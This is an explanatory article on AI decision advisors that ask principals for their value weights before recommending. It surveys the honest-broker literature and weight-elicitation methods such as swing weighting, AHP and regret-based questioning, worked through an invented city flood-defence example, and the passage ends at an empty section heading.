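# AI Advisors That Ask Decision Makers for Their Value Weights Before Advising

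## How an advisor that asks about values first is meant to work

An AI advisor is a program that helps a person or organisation, called the *principal*, choose between courses of action. Today it is usually built on a large language model, which is software trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. Most AI advisors take a description of the problem and return an answer. A less common kind first asks the principal what matters to them and how much, then works out which option fits. Asking questions to get the principal's values into a form the advisor can use is called *elicitation*.

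The principal supplies the values, and the advisor supplies facts about the options and does the arithmetic that combines the two. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) models the common situation in which an expert such as a radiologist forms a judgment, receives the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. Every case in the model has a correct label, so asking the radiologist about her values first would add little, although how bad a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm is still a question of value. Asking first is more useful for a decision with no correct label, such as a city's choice of flood defences, where two mayors could agree on every forecast and still choose differently without either necessarily making a mistake.

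### Where the idea comes from

The same split has long come up in arguments about what scientists may tell governments. More than a century ago, in *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber told students that a teacher can help someone facing a practical choice by explaining that if they take "such and such a stand", experience shows which means they have to use and which side effects come with them. The student then has to decide whether the end is worth those means. Weber thought a teacher who went further had become a demagogue.

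The best-known modern version is the *honest broker*. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke's summary of the framework in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome. An honest broker tries to clarify the options or add to them. In the book's definition, quoted in Adler's *Devaluing Science* (2007), the decision maker then reduces the choice "based on his or her own preferences and values". Pielke's everyday example is a travel website such as Expedia, which shows travellers their options without telling them which to choose. He accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their preferences as findings.

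Pielke's broker stops at a list of options, and on a hard decision even a good list can leave a mayor about as stuck as before. Conditional advice, of the form "if you value X, choose Y", helps the mayor choose among them. The philosopher Martin Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, distinguishes promoting a goal from presupposing it. An adviser who writes "if the aim is to keep hospitals from overflowing, close the schools" presupposes an aim without endorsing it. Carrier wants advisers to draw up several packages like this. In an epidemic, one might put public health first, another the economy, and another individual liberty, and elected bodies would choose among them.

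*Hypothetical value judgements* (Schurz 2024) gives a numerical example in which seismologists put the chance of a serious earthquake in the next few days at 5 per cent. Staying home brings no loss if there is no earthquake and a great loss if there is, while evacuating brings a smaller loss either way. Evacuating is the better bet when the loss from being caught at home is more than 20 times the loss from evacuating, because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. The seismologists can tell residents this threshold and leave the decision to them. A mother with children and a farmer with livestock may hear the same forecast and choose differently.

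Schurz contrasts two statements by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. In December 2020 it declared a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". A year later it set out two options, a lockdown for everyone or contact restrictions for the unvaccinated only, so that a citizen could reject the first without seeming to reject the science. Schurz also wants conditional advice to list the side effects of whatever it recommends, since people agree to a goal more readily when nobody has mentioned the side effects of pursuing it.

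The weak point of this approach is its assumption that facts are free of values. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) argue in *Cartography of pathways* that scientists cannot recommend even the means to a policy goal in a value-neutral way. Carrier gives an example from climate economics. William Nordhaus discounted future benefits at 6 per cent a year and concluded that spending on climate protection now would not pay, while Nicholas Stern used 1.4 per cent and concluded that it would. Nordhaus had taken his rate from the interest rates of the time, which made it look like a fact. Stern objected that choosing the rate is an ethical matter because it determines how generations share a burden, and Nordhaus then made the rate adjustable in his model.

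An AI advisor could do the same with any such number and ask the principal about it. This only works for values that somebody has noticed, though. Carrier accepts that researchers make value-laden choices in technical details that nobody could sensibly leave to politicians, and he settles for declaring the general principles behind those choices.

### Three ways to build the advisor

Few AI advisors are honest brokers. In the dominant line of work, according to *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), the model predicts and recommends, and the user then accepts or rejects the advice. In an extreme example from *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), researchers instructed a language model to "take a clear side", never call two options equally good, and answer in two to four sentences. A variant adds the user's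 age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity to tailor the advice. Neither version includes an instruction to ask the user anything.

An advisor that recommends an option outright is quick, and its advice is easy to act on, but it does not reliably improve decisions even when there is a right answer. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a survey that found 56 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people with AI help did worse than they could have done alone. A further problem arises when the answer depends on values, because any weights the decision maker does not supply come from the model's training.

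Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, compared the choices of leading models with those of a panel of American physicians on 50 clinical dilemmas. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, but they gave highly consistent verdicts when asked again, even on cases that sharply split the physicians. Most models' priorities fell within the physicians' range. The worry is that a single model would apply the same priorities to every patient who consulted it.

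An advisor at the other end only lists options and evidence. Miller proposed this approach for AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it *evaluative AI*. The tool may filter out unlikely options, but the user decides which of the rest to examine, and the tool shows the evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this approach with the usual "recommend and defend" but acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer the ease of a plain recommendation.

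The experimental evidence is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people rejected sound AI help less often when a tool gave evidence on both sides than when it gave only explanations. They also relied more on the evidence in front of them and less on their own background knowledge, which is an awkward result for a design meant to leave the judgment to the person. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, participants ranked a synthesis of the information as more effective than no AI support, both with and without a recommendation. These rankings are participants' opinions, which are weaker evidence than better decisions would be.

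An advisor that asks first is meant to give a specific recommendation while leaving the values to the decision maker. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) suggests why this is hard. It compared RecommendAI, which offers suggestions, with ExtendAI, which responds to reasoning the user has already written down. Some participants felt that RecommendAI's immediate suggestions shut them out of the decision, while ExtendAI tended to expose blind spots in their own rationale. The paper concluded that more specific suggestions are easier to act on but leave less room for the user's own thinking. ExtendAI is the closer of the two to an advisor that asks first, but it does not collect value weights, so the result applies only by analogy.

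Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, distinguish eliciting preferences to predict what someone will choose from eliciting them to help her choose in line with her own objectives. Age and political affiliation might be enough for prediction, but Carenini and Poole argue that even an accurate guess is not enough to help her choose. If software shortens the interview by assuming that a decision maker shares the preferences of similar users, she never thinks through the trade-offs, and she may then neither understand nor accept the advice.

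### From questions to a score

The design runs in five steps.

1. The principal and the advisor settle the *criteria*, the respects in which they will compare the options, such as cost.
2. The principal gives each criterion a *weight*, a number for its share in an option's total score, with all the weights summing to 1. She also names any *commitment*, an ethical rule that she will not trade against other gains.
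3. The advisor gathers the facts on each option, puts them on a common scale and works out the scores. Options that break a commitment drop out.
4. The advisor recommends an option and shows the weights that put it on top.
5. The principal looks at the result and corrects whatever seems wrong, and the advisor runs the calculation again.

Carenini and Poole trace the idea of putting values before options to Ralph Keeney's *value-focused thinking*. People usually do the reverse. When offered a new job, for example, most compare it with the one they have. Keeney would have them first work out what they want from a job, then consider the offer alongside other jobs that might provide it. People who start with the options they have may not look for others, as when a mayor given three proposals never asks the engineers for a fourth.

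A *decision rule* is the procedure that turns scores and weights into a recommendation, and the simplest common one is the additive score:

score = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + … + (weightₙ × valueₙ)

Each value runs from 0, for the worst level of a criterion among the options, to 1, for the best. In the simplest version, values change linearly between the two, so an option priced halfway between the most expensive and the cheapest gets 0.5 on cost. This assumes that equal changes in a criterion matter equally, which the principal may not believe. The sum also lets a high value on one criterion make up for a low value on another. Someone who would refuse any plan that floods more than 500 homes, however cheap, is following a different rule, close to what Carenini and Poole describe as elimination by aspects.

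The additive score is a form of multi-criteria decision analysis. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* lets officials use these methods to cut a long list of options to a short one, after which they must do a proper cost-benefit analysis. It also warns them not to confuse these methods with "simple scoring and weighting", which does not fully examine the trade-offs.

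### A flood plan

In an invented example of the arithmetic, the mayor of a low-lying city is choosing between a sea wall, a retreat from the lowest districts, and a set of pumps. The figures in brackets are values between 0 and 1.

| Plan | Homes flooded per decade | Cost | Households moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 200 (1) | $500m (0) | 100 (0.875) |
| Retreat | 400 (0.889) | $300m (0.5) | 800 (0) |
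| Pumps | 2,000 (0) | $100m (1) | 0 (1) |

For example, Retreat scores 0.889 on flooding because it spares 1,600 more homes than Pumps, and the gap between the worst and best plans is 1,800 homes (1,600 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 0.889).

Suppose the mayor puts 0.5 on flooding, 0.3 on cost and 0.2 on relocation. The 0.5 refers to the change from 2,000 flooded homes to 200, and not to flooding in general, which is why careful interviewers ask about that whole change (the method is called swing weighting). The scores are:

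- Wall: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.675
- Retreat: 0.5 × 0.889 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.594
- Pumps: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.500

The advisor recommends the wall. Now suppose she is more worried about the budget and gives weights of 0.4 to flooding, 0.4 to cost and 0.2 to relocation. The wall is the best plan on flooding and the worst on cost, so its score falls by 0.1 to 0.575. The score for pumps rises by 0.1 to 0.600, and retreat comes last with 0.556. The advisor therefore recommends pumps, although the facts in the table have not changed.

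The advisor that asks first can tell the mayor that she should build the wall if she puts half the weight on flooding, and buy the pumps if she gives flooding and cost 0.4 each. She can verify both statements by hand. An advisor that recommends outright would have named one plan, using weights she never saw, and one that only lists options would have given her just the table.

When a decision maker revises her weights, the arithmetic can't show why. If the mayor sees Pumps ranked first and recoils at 2,000 flooded homes, she may have learnt that a weight of 0.4 was too low, or she may be adjusting the weights until they give her the wall she wanted all along.

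She may also have no settled weights to report. Carenini and Poole note, from behavioural research on *constructed preferences*, that people often lack settled preferences on unfamiliar matters and form them while answering. Another interview next week might produce different weights, and a shift of one tenth was enough to change the advice from the wall to the pumps.

The way the advisor asks its questions may also affect the weights. The mayor might give flooding a weight of 0.5 if the advisor asks at length about ruined living rooms before it gets to the budget, but 0.4 if it starts with the tax bill. She could take either number for her own considered view.

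The remaining doubt is about *built-in values*, the value choices that come from the advisor's developer or training and not from the principal. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay published by 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, argues against Pielke that all analysis serves a particular constituency. Pielke thinks honest brokering is very hard for any one individual and would rather give it to a committee. In the flood plan, somebody chose the three criteria of flooding, cost and relocation. Wildlife is not among them, and the mayor's answers about those three will not add it.

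## Choosing criteria and turning priorities into weights

Leaving a criterion out of the flood plan has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If nobody thinks of relocation, the mayor's weights of 0.5 for flooding and 0.3 for cost must be rescaled to add up to 1, which makes them 0.625 and 0.375. Wall then scores 0.625, Pumps scores 0.375, and Retreat wins with 0.743 (0.625 × 0.889 + 0.375 × 0.5). The advisor would recommend moving 800 households because relocation did not count against Retreat.

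A mayor would probably notice this omission because the plan's name points to it. She is less likely to notice a missing criterion that isn't mentioned in any of the options, such as who pays for upkeep in thirty years.

### Drawing up the list

Keeney's value-focused thinking, which considers wants before options, depends on knowing which wants are ends in themselves. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, call an objective *fundamental* if the person wants it for its own sake in the decision at hand, and a *means* objective if it only helps to bring about something else. "Increase my knowledge" is a means to "increase my salary" for someone who studies only to earn more, but a fundamental objective for someone who enjoys knowing things. An advisor therefore has to ask the principal why she wants each objective before it can sort them into the two types.

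The distinction matters because an additive score counts a benefit every time it is listed. If the mayor lists both "higher sea defences" and "fewer flooded homes", the wall is credited twice for the same protection. Means objectives are still useful for thinking up new options. A mayor who listed "higher sea defences" could ask what else keeps water out of people's homes, and might think of raising the houses.

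An interviewer can also start from the options and derive criteria by asking how the wall and the pumps differ. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, suspect that starting from general aims produces criteria that are hard to relate to particular options, and that starting from the options produces criteria that do not carry over to the next decision. They present this as a question for research. In the flood plan, starting from the options would miss wildlife if all three plans harmed it equally. The omission would not affect the present choice, since a criterion on which the options tie cannot change their order, but it would matter if an engineer proposed a plan that spared the marshes.

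People leave out objectives whichever way the interviewer works. Bond and his co-authors tested this with MBA students at eight universities on the American East Coast. The students had recently chosen a business school, and the researchers asked them to imagine choosing again and write down every objective that mattered. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a list of 28, which included "availability of electives" and "geographic location". Finally, they matched the ticked items to the ones they had written down and ranked their top ten.

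The 62 students who completed the forms correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the list. On average, four of a student's top ten objectives came from the list. Of the students, 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 10 per cent had missed the one they ranked first. Across three studies, including one on summer internships that students were choosing at the time, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant. Executives at a high-tech firm showed the same pattern.

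Some ticks may stand for criteria that merely sounded sensible, since ticking a box takes no effort and the researchers wrote the list. The rankings only partly settle this concern, because the students made them after reading the list. Still, politeness is unlikely to explain all the ticks, since one student in ten failed to write down the criterion they then ranked first.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, then asked people why they had missed so many objectives. In this study, 94 students listed what they wanted from a poster for their room and then saw a list of 36 objectives. Of the 78 who offered a usable explanation, about 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly ("got too focused") and about 36 per cent described not thinking deeply enough. People don't always judge their own thinking accurately, but the two explanations suggest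 different remedies, and the researchers tested several in three experiments. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories to think within, or when they were told that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Showing them a few sample objectives helped less.

An advisor could easily apply these results by letting the mayor write her own list, warning her that most people miss important items, and asking again under headings such as "during construction" and "after thirty years". It would show her a ready-made list only after these steps, because the author of that list, whether an engineer or a language model, has already decided what belongs on it.

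### Swing weighting

Once the mayor has chosen flooding, cost and relocation as her criteria, the advisor needs a weight for each. In swing weighting, she compares *swings*, where a swing is the change on one criterion from the worst level among the options to the best.

1. The advisor describes an imaginary plan that has the worst level on every criterion: 2,000 homes flooded per decade, a cost of $500m and 800 households moved.
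2. It asks which single criterion the mayor would most like to change from worst to best. She picks flooding, from 2,000 homes to 200, and the advisor gives that swing 100 points.
3. It asks what the other swings are worth to her beside those 100 points. She gives 60 to cutting the cost from $500m to $100m, and 40 to moving nobody instead of 800 households.
4. It divides each figure by the total of 200 points, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

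From these weights, the advisor can calculate how much money the mayor would give up to avoid each flooded home, and show her the result. The flooding weight of 0.5 is spread over 1,800 homes, so each flooded home avoided adds about 0.000278 to a plan's score. The cost weight of 0.3 is spread over $400m, so each million dollars saved adds 0.00075. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.37, so her weights imply that each flooded home avoided per decade is worth about $370,000. This is a *trade-off rate*, the amount of one criterion that she would give up for one unit of another.

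The same calculation for relocation gives 0.2 ÷ 800 = 0.00025 per household, or about $333,000. By her points, forcing a family to leave for good is slightly less bad than having one more home flood each decade. If she disagrees, she can raise the 40 points. She can make this check without thinking about weights.

An advisor can also begin with prices. In *trade-off weighting*, as Morton and Fasolo describe it, the respondent adjusts the level of one criterion until a swing on it balances a swing on another. The advisor might ask how much the city would pay to go from 2,000 flooded homes to 200. If the mayor says about $667m, her answer matches 100 points for flooding and 60 for cost. If she says $400m, flooding and cost should get equal weight. With relocation at 0.2, that gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the weights under which the advisor recommends pumps. If her points and prices imply different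 weights, she needs to reconsider at least one of them.

Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, write that their students say they understand swing weights but go back to rating general importance as soon as they meet a criterion they think they know. The paper's remedy is a three-by-three grid, with importance to the decision along the top and variation among the options down the side. A criterion that is high on both must get more weight than any criterion in another cell, and weights fall towards the opposite corner. The rules don't determine the order of every pair, so a very important criterion that hardly varies may weigh more or less than a moderately important one that varies a lot.

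Unlike the usual points methods, the grid also leaves a record of why each criterion got its weight. US Army analysts needed such a record for the 2005 round of base closures, when the law required them to evaluate about 100 installations with the same model. Three experienced analysts spent several hours just defining what "importance" and "variation" would mean for an army base, so an AI advisor that sets weights after asking two questions is probably skipping part of the work.

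### Why importance needs a range

The simplest question an advisor could ask is how important flooding is compared with cost. Parnell and Trainor call such questions inadequately defined, because a weight has to reflect how much the options differ as well as how much the criterion matters. Morton and Fasolo say they refuse to answer them. In their example of flat-hunting in London, if every flat on offer is cramped, space should carry little weight, even for a buyer who cares about it a great deal.

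In the flood example, suppose an engineer proposes a fourth plan, a tidal barrier that floods as many homes and moves as many households as the wall, but costs $900m. Nobody should choose it, since the wall does the same for $400m less. Yet the cost criterion now runs from $100m to $900m. If the mayor leaves its weight at 0.3 because cost is "just as important as before", that weight is spread over $800m, and each million dollars counts for only 0.000375. Her weights now imply that preventing one home from flooding is worth about $741,000, up from about $370,000, though she didn't mean to change that value.

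The wall still scores highest for this mayor. For the mayor with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, adding the barrier changes the recommendation from pumps to the wall, even though no sensible person would build the barrier. The barrier widens the cost scale, which raises the $500m wall's cost value from 0 to 0.5 and its total score from 0.575 to 0.775, while pumps stays at 0.600.

The correction is to double the points for cost from 100 to 200, because its swing has doubled, and to leave flooding at 100 and relocation at 50. The weights become about 0.286 for flooding, 0.571 for cost and 0.143 for relocation, and pumps again scores higher than the wall, 0.714 to 0.696. An advisor can make this adjustment by itself as long as value changes linearly with cost. It can also avoid the problem by fixing the scale in advance, say from zero to a billion dollars, so that new plans do not stretch it. The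 mayor would then have to judge swings wider than the differences among her actual options.

Left to themselves, people don't adjust their weights enough to the range of each criterion. Morton and Fasolo read the experiments as showing that direct judgments of importance barely respond to the range, and that swing and trade-off weights respond more, though still less than the theory requires. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reports the consequences in real cases. In a decision about wind farms, where participants arranged cards in order of importance, one participant gave seven times as much weight to a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, as to a difference of 117 million euros in investment costs. In another case, participants who rated criteria directly gave economic objectives a low weight, and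 two of them were then surprised to see the most expensive option come first.

### How the list itself moves the weights

An advisor that prompts the mayor well will end up with a longer list of criteria, and how it divides them changes the weights. When people weight the parts of a criterion separately, the parts together usually get more weight than the whole did. Researchers call this *splitting bias*. Morton and Fasolo trace it to a general tendency to spread any quantity fairly evenly over the categories people are shown.

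In points, the budget-minded mayor's weights are 100 for flooding, 100 for cost and 50 for relocation. Now the advisor splits flooding into damage to homes and danger to life. If she divided the original 100 points evenly, each half would get 50. She is more likely to think 50 is too low for danger to life and give each half 70. Flooding then gets 140 of 290 points, or 0.48 of the total, up from 0.4. If the plans score the same on both halves as they did on homes flooded, the wall's overall score is 0.634 and the pumps' is 0.517. Splitting one criterion has reversed the advice, though no facts about the plans have changed.

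Marttunen and colleagues found fifteen experimental studies of weighting biases, five of them mainly about splitting. All the splitting experiments found differences between split and unsplit weights. The bias appeared even when the experimenters had told participants to avoid it. Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical decisions.

Marttunen and colleagues therefore studied real decisions. They collected 61 published applications, mostly in water and energy planning, with 230 sets of weights in total.

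Splitting is hard to study in real cases, because nobody weights the same decision twice with different lists. Researchers could still examine the shape of the lists. Most applications used *hierarchical weighting*, in which people first weight a few main criteria and then divide each weight among the sub-criteria below it. If seven sub-criteria are equally important, with two under heading A and five under heading B, each should get a seventh of the total, so B should get 2.5 times the weight of A. Someone who gives A and B half each leaves the two items under A with 0.25 apiece and the five under B with 0.1.

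In 71 per cent of the 103 sets of weights that allowed the comparison, the average sub-criterion under the heading with the fewest sub-criteria got more weight than the average one under the heading with the most. Marttunen and colleagues call this *asymmetry bias*. Putting more items under a heading in hierarchical weighting therefore tends to reduce each item's weight, whereas splitting an item on a flat list tends to raise its total weight.

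In lists with more than 15 items at the lowest level, 71 per cent of the items got a weight of 0.05 or less. In three cases, the five to eight least important criteria together weighed as much as the most important one. The researchers suggest simplifying any list longer than 15 items, but this seems to conflict with the finding that people forget half of what matters to them. An advisor can address both problems by prompting for a wide range of criteria at the start and then having the principal herself merge or remove items.

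The study found no sign that people simply give everything the same weight. The lowest and highest weights among the main criteria averaged 0.15 and 0.43. In the sets of weights that included both environmental and economic criteria, the environmental ones averaged 0.38 and the economic ones 0.22. That difference might reflect what people really valued, or it might arise because few participants would have had to pay. The sample was hand-picked, with many Swiss and Finnish cases, and a single application could supply up to 25 sets of weights. Nobody knows the true weights in any of these cases, so a pattern that looks like a bias could in principle be a sincere opinion.

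### Comparing criteria in pairs

In some methods, the principal compares criteria two at a time instead of assigning points. The best known is the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), developed by Thomas Saaty and used in 20 of the 61 applications. For each pair, the principal rates how much more important one criterion is than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme), where 3 means moderately more important.

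Suppose the mayor answers 3 for flooding over cost, cost over relocation, and flooding over relocation. The advisor puts these answers in a table and enters 1/3 for each reverse comparison.

| | Flooding | Cost | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Relocation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

With three criteria, multiplying the entries in each row and taking the cube root gives 2.08, 1 and 0.48. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135.

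Her answers are not quite consistent. If flooding matters three times as much as cost, and cost matters three times as much as relocation, then flooding should matter nine times as much as relocation, but she said three times. AHP measures this inconsistency with a *consistency ratio*, which takes three steps to calculate.

1. Multiply the flooding row by the weights and add up: 0.584 + 3 × 0.281 + 3 × 0.135 ≈ 1.832. Divide by flooding's own weight. The result is about 3.136, and the other rows give the same. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of criteria.
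2. Subtract 3 and divide by 2, one less than the number of criteria. This gives a consistency index of about 0.068.
3. Divide by 0.58, the average index that Saaty reported for tables of this size filled in at random. The ratio is about 0.12.

Saaty's rule of thumb is to recheck the answers if the ratio is above 0.1. If the mayor had answered 4 for flooding over relocation, the ratio would have been about 0.06, which is within the limit.

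The ratio helps catch slips, but it only measures whether the answers agree with each other. A bored mayor who answers 1 to every question gets a perfect score of zero. A mayor whose priorities are coherent can still fail if they differ greatly in importance. If flooding matters five times as much to her as cost, and cost five times as much as relocation, the consistent answer for flooding against relocation is 25. The scale stops at 9, and even if she answers 9, her ratio comes out just over the 0.1 limit.

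The scale also caps the top criterion's weight at 0.75 when there are four criteria and 0.50 when there are ten, however strongly the principal feels. AHP's questions usually leave out the ranges, as Marttunen and colleagues note, so AHP has the same problem with "importance" unless the advisor words each question as a comparison of swings.

The number of questions also grows quickly, with ten criteria making 45 pairs. Jafar Rezaei's *best-worst method* needs only 17 comparisons for ten criteria. The principal names the most important and the least important criterion, then uses the same 1-to-9 scale to compare the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. A small optimisation then finds the weights that make the largest deviation from her answers as small as possible.

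With only three criteria, the two methods use the same three comparisons. The mayor's answers of 3, 3 and 3 give best-worst weights of 0.600 for flooding, 0.257 for cost and 0.143 for relocation. Her answers imply that the weight for flooding should be three times the weight for cost, or 0.771, so the flooding weight is 0.171 too low. The weights are off by the same amount on the other two comparisons, and no other set of weights has a smaller maximum error.

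### The number an interview starts from

In swing weighting, the principal starts at 100 and works down. With the *simple multi-attribute rating technique*, or SMART, she instead ranks the criteria, gives the least important one 10 points, and works up. Ward Edwards introduced SMART in 1977, but the original version did not account for ranges. Parnell and Trainor quote a 1994 paper in which Edwards and his co-author Barron called it "not intellectually acceptable" for that reason.

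The starting numbers could matter because of *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they see. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25 per cent on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45 per cent.

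Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, looked for anchoring bias in the weights people give. They recruited 146 people at universities in Tehran, nearly all from management and industrial engineering and all familiar with methods for eliciting weights. Participants weighted cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort as criteria for choosing between bus, rapid-transit bus, taxi and metro for a trip across the city between two fixed points. Each participant used SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method, in random order, so that the methods could be compared on the same people.

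The scores stayed near where they started. About 55 per cent of participants gave scores below 50 under SMART, against about 17 per cent under swing weighting. The weights followed. These are the averages for the 84 people who named the same most and least important criterion under all three methods:

| Criterion, by rank | Swing | SMART | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
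| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

Swing weighting gave the most even weights. Someone who starts at 100 and doesn't come down far enough gives the minor criteria too many points. The best-worst method gave the most uneven weights, although its weight for the least important criterion did not differ significantly from SMART's.

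Rezaei and his co-authors conclude that the best-worst method is less prone to anchoring, because it makes people judge from both ends and the two biases cancel out. They have less evidence for this than for the differences between methods. Their conclusion rests on the argument that SMART and swing weighting both give minor criteria too much weight, so steeper weights must be nearer the truth. Rezaei had earlier found support for this in an estimation task with known answers, but a transport choice has no known answer, and Rezaei and colleagues concede that the best-worst method might overcorrect. Rezaei also invented the best-worst method. Other comparisons are less clear-cut. Marttunen and colleagues cite one in which swing, trade-off and direct rating gave weights that did not differ.

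The table covers only the 108 of 146 participants who named the same most and least important criteria under both SMART and swing weighting. The other 38, about a quarter, may be more informative. They changed at least one of those criteria between methods, so for them the method affected which criterion ranked first or last, as well as the size of its weight. These results come from a single experiment about an everyday journey.

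An advisor could ask for weights twice, starting once from the most important criterion and once from the least important, and compare the results. Rezaei and colleagues mention a participant in an earlier study who gave three criteria 100, 90 and 70 points under swing weighting and 40, 20 and 10 under SMART. If those were the mayor's points for flooding, cost and relocation, the wall would win either way. With the SMART points, the wall would score 0.696, Retreat 0.651 and pumps 0.429. With the swing points, the wall would only just beat pumps, by 0.620 to 0.615.

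## Choosing which question to ask next

If two ways of asking produce different weights for the mayor but lead to the same plan, the advisor does not need to find out which weights are better. It can ask only questions whose answers might change the advice. This is the idea behind *adaptive elicitation*, in which the advisor chooses each question based on the answers it already has. AHP, by contrast, asks everyone with ten criteria to compare the same 45 pairs.

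### One question for the flood plan

Suppose the mayor has settled on a weight of 0.2 for relocation, so flooding and cost share the other 0.8. If f is the flooding weight, the cost weight is 0.8 − f, and the scores depend on f alone:

- Wall: f + 0.175
- Retreat: 0.389f + 0.4
- Pumps: 1 − f

Wall beats Pumps when the flooding weight f is above 0.4125. At that threshold the cost weight is 0.3875, so the trade-off rate is (0.4125 ÷ 1,800) ÷ (0.3875 ÷ 400), or about $237,000 for each flooded home avoided per decade. The wall costs $400m more than the pumps and also moves 100 households, which these weights treat as equivalent to another $26m. Dividing the total of $426m by 1,800 homes gives the same rate. Retreat never comes first, because it overtakes Pumps only when f reaches 0.432, and Wall is already ahead of both by then.

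The advisor can therefore settle the choice by asking whether sparing one home from flooding each decade is worth more than $237,000 to the city. If the mayor says yes, the advisor recommends the wall, whether her own figure is $300,000 or $3m.

The mayor does not have to name an exact figure either. *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences* (Troffaes and Sahlin, 2017) describes a method in which respondents give a lower and an upper limit instead of the single score that ordinary swing weighting requires. Each limit becomes an inequality that the weights must satisfy. If the mayor says "at least $250,000 and at most $500,000", her flooding weight lies between about 0.42 and 0.55, and the wall is the better option throughout that range.

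The advisor can rule out Retreat once it knows that the relocation weight is above about 0.176. Within that range, the weight slightly changes the break-even rate between Wall and Pumps. At a relocation weight of 0.3, for example, the rate is $247,000.

### Cutting away weights

With more criteria, the advisor can't solve the problem by hand, but it can keep track of every set of weights that the answers allow. If the mayor prefers an imaginary plan x to another plan y, her weights must give x at least as high a score as y. After several answers, the remaining set is:

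W = {w : no weight is negative, the weights sum to 1, and w · (x − y) ≥ 0 for every answer "x rather than y"}

Here w · (x − y) is the score of x minus the score of y. Each answer eliminates the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the set, called a *cutting plane*. The advisor asks the mayor about two plans that tie under weights near the middle of the set, so that either answer eliminates a large part of it.

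With relocation fixed at 0.2, the flooding weight can be anything from 0 to 0.8. The middle is 0.4, or $222,000 per home. If the mayor says a home is worth more, the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.8. The next middle is 0.6, or $667,000 per home. If she says a home is worth less, the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.6. Two answers have removed three quarters of the range, but the advice is still open because Pumps is the best option only between 0.4 and 0.4125.

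A single wrong answer can rule out the mayor's true weights, and no later question brings them back. To allow for such mistakes, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, keep any weights under which the preferred plan scores no more than a small margin below the other.

### Asking what could change the advice

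The halving procedure spent its questions on the whole range of weights, although only a sliver of it mattered. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, choose questions by *regret*, which is how far an option's score falls below the best option's score under a given set of weights. The advisor works out the worst case for an option x over all the weights still possible:

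maximum regret of x = max over w in W of [best score of any option under w − score of x under w]

When the flooding weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, Wall's maximum regret is 0.025, at a weight of 0.4, where Wall scores 0.575 and Pumps scores 0.600. Pumps has a maximum regret of 0.375, at a weight of 0.6. The advisor would provisionally recommend the wall, and only a question about the bottom of the range could change that recommendation. The advisor could also stop asking questions if the mayor is willing to risk a loss of 0.025.

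Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions, including one that always halves the largest remaining gap in what the advisor knows about the person's preferences. That method had the best theoretical guarantees, but one that concentrated on the preferences relevant to the current recommendation worked much better in practice. Their explanation is that a good decision often requires knowing only a small part of the person's preferences, and finding the very best option may take more effort than the improvement is worth.

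The disadvantage is that the answers may be of little use for the next decision. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a small regret over one set of options does not guarantee a small regret over another. Suppose an engineer offers the mayor a higher wall that would spare the last 200 homes for another $100m, or $500,000 per home. An advisor that knows only that she would pay more than $237,000 per home cannot tell whether she would accept.

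### Asking what would teach the advisor most

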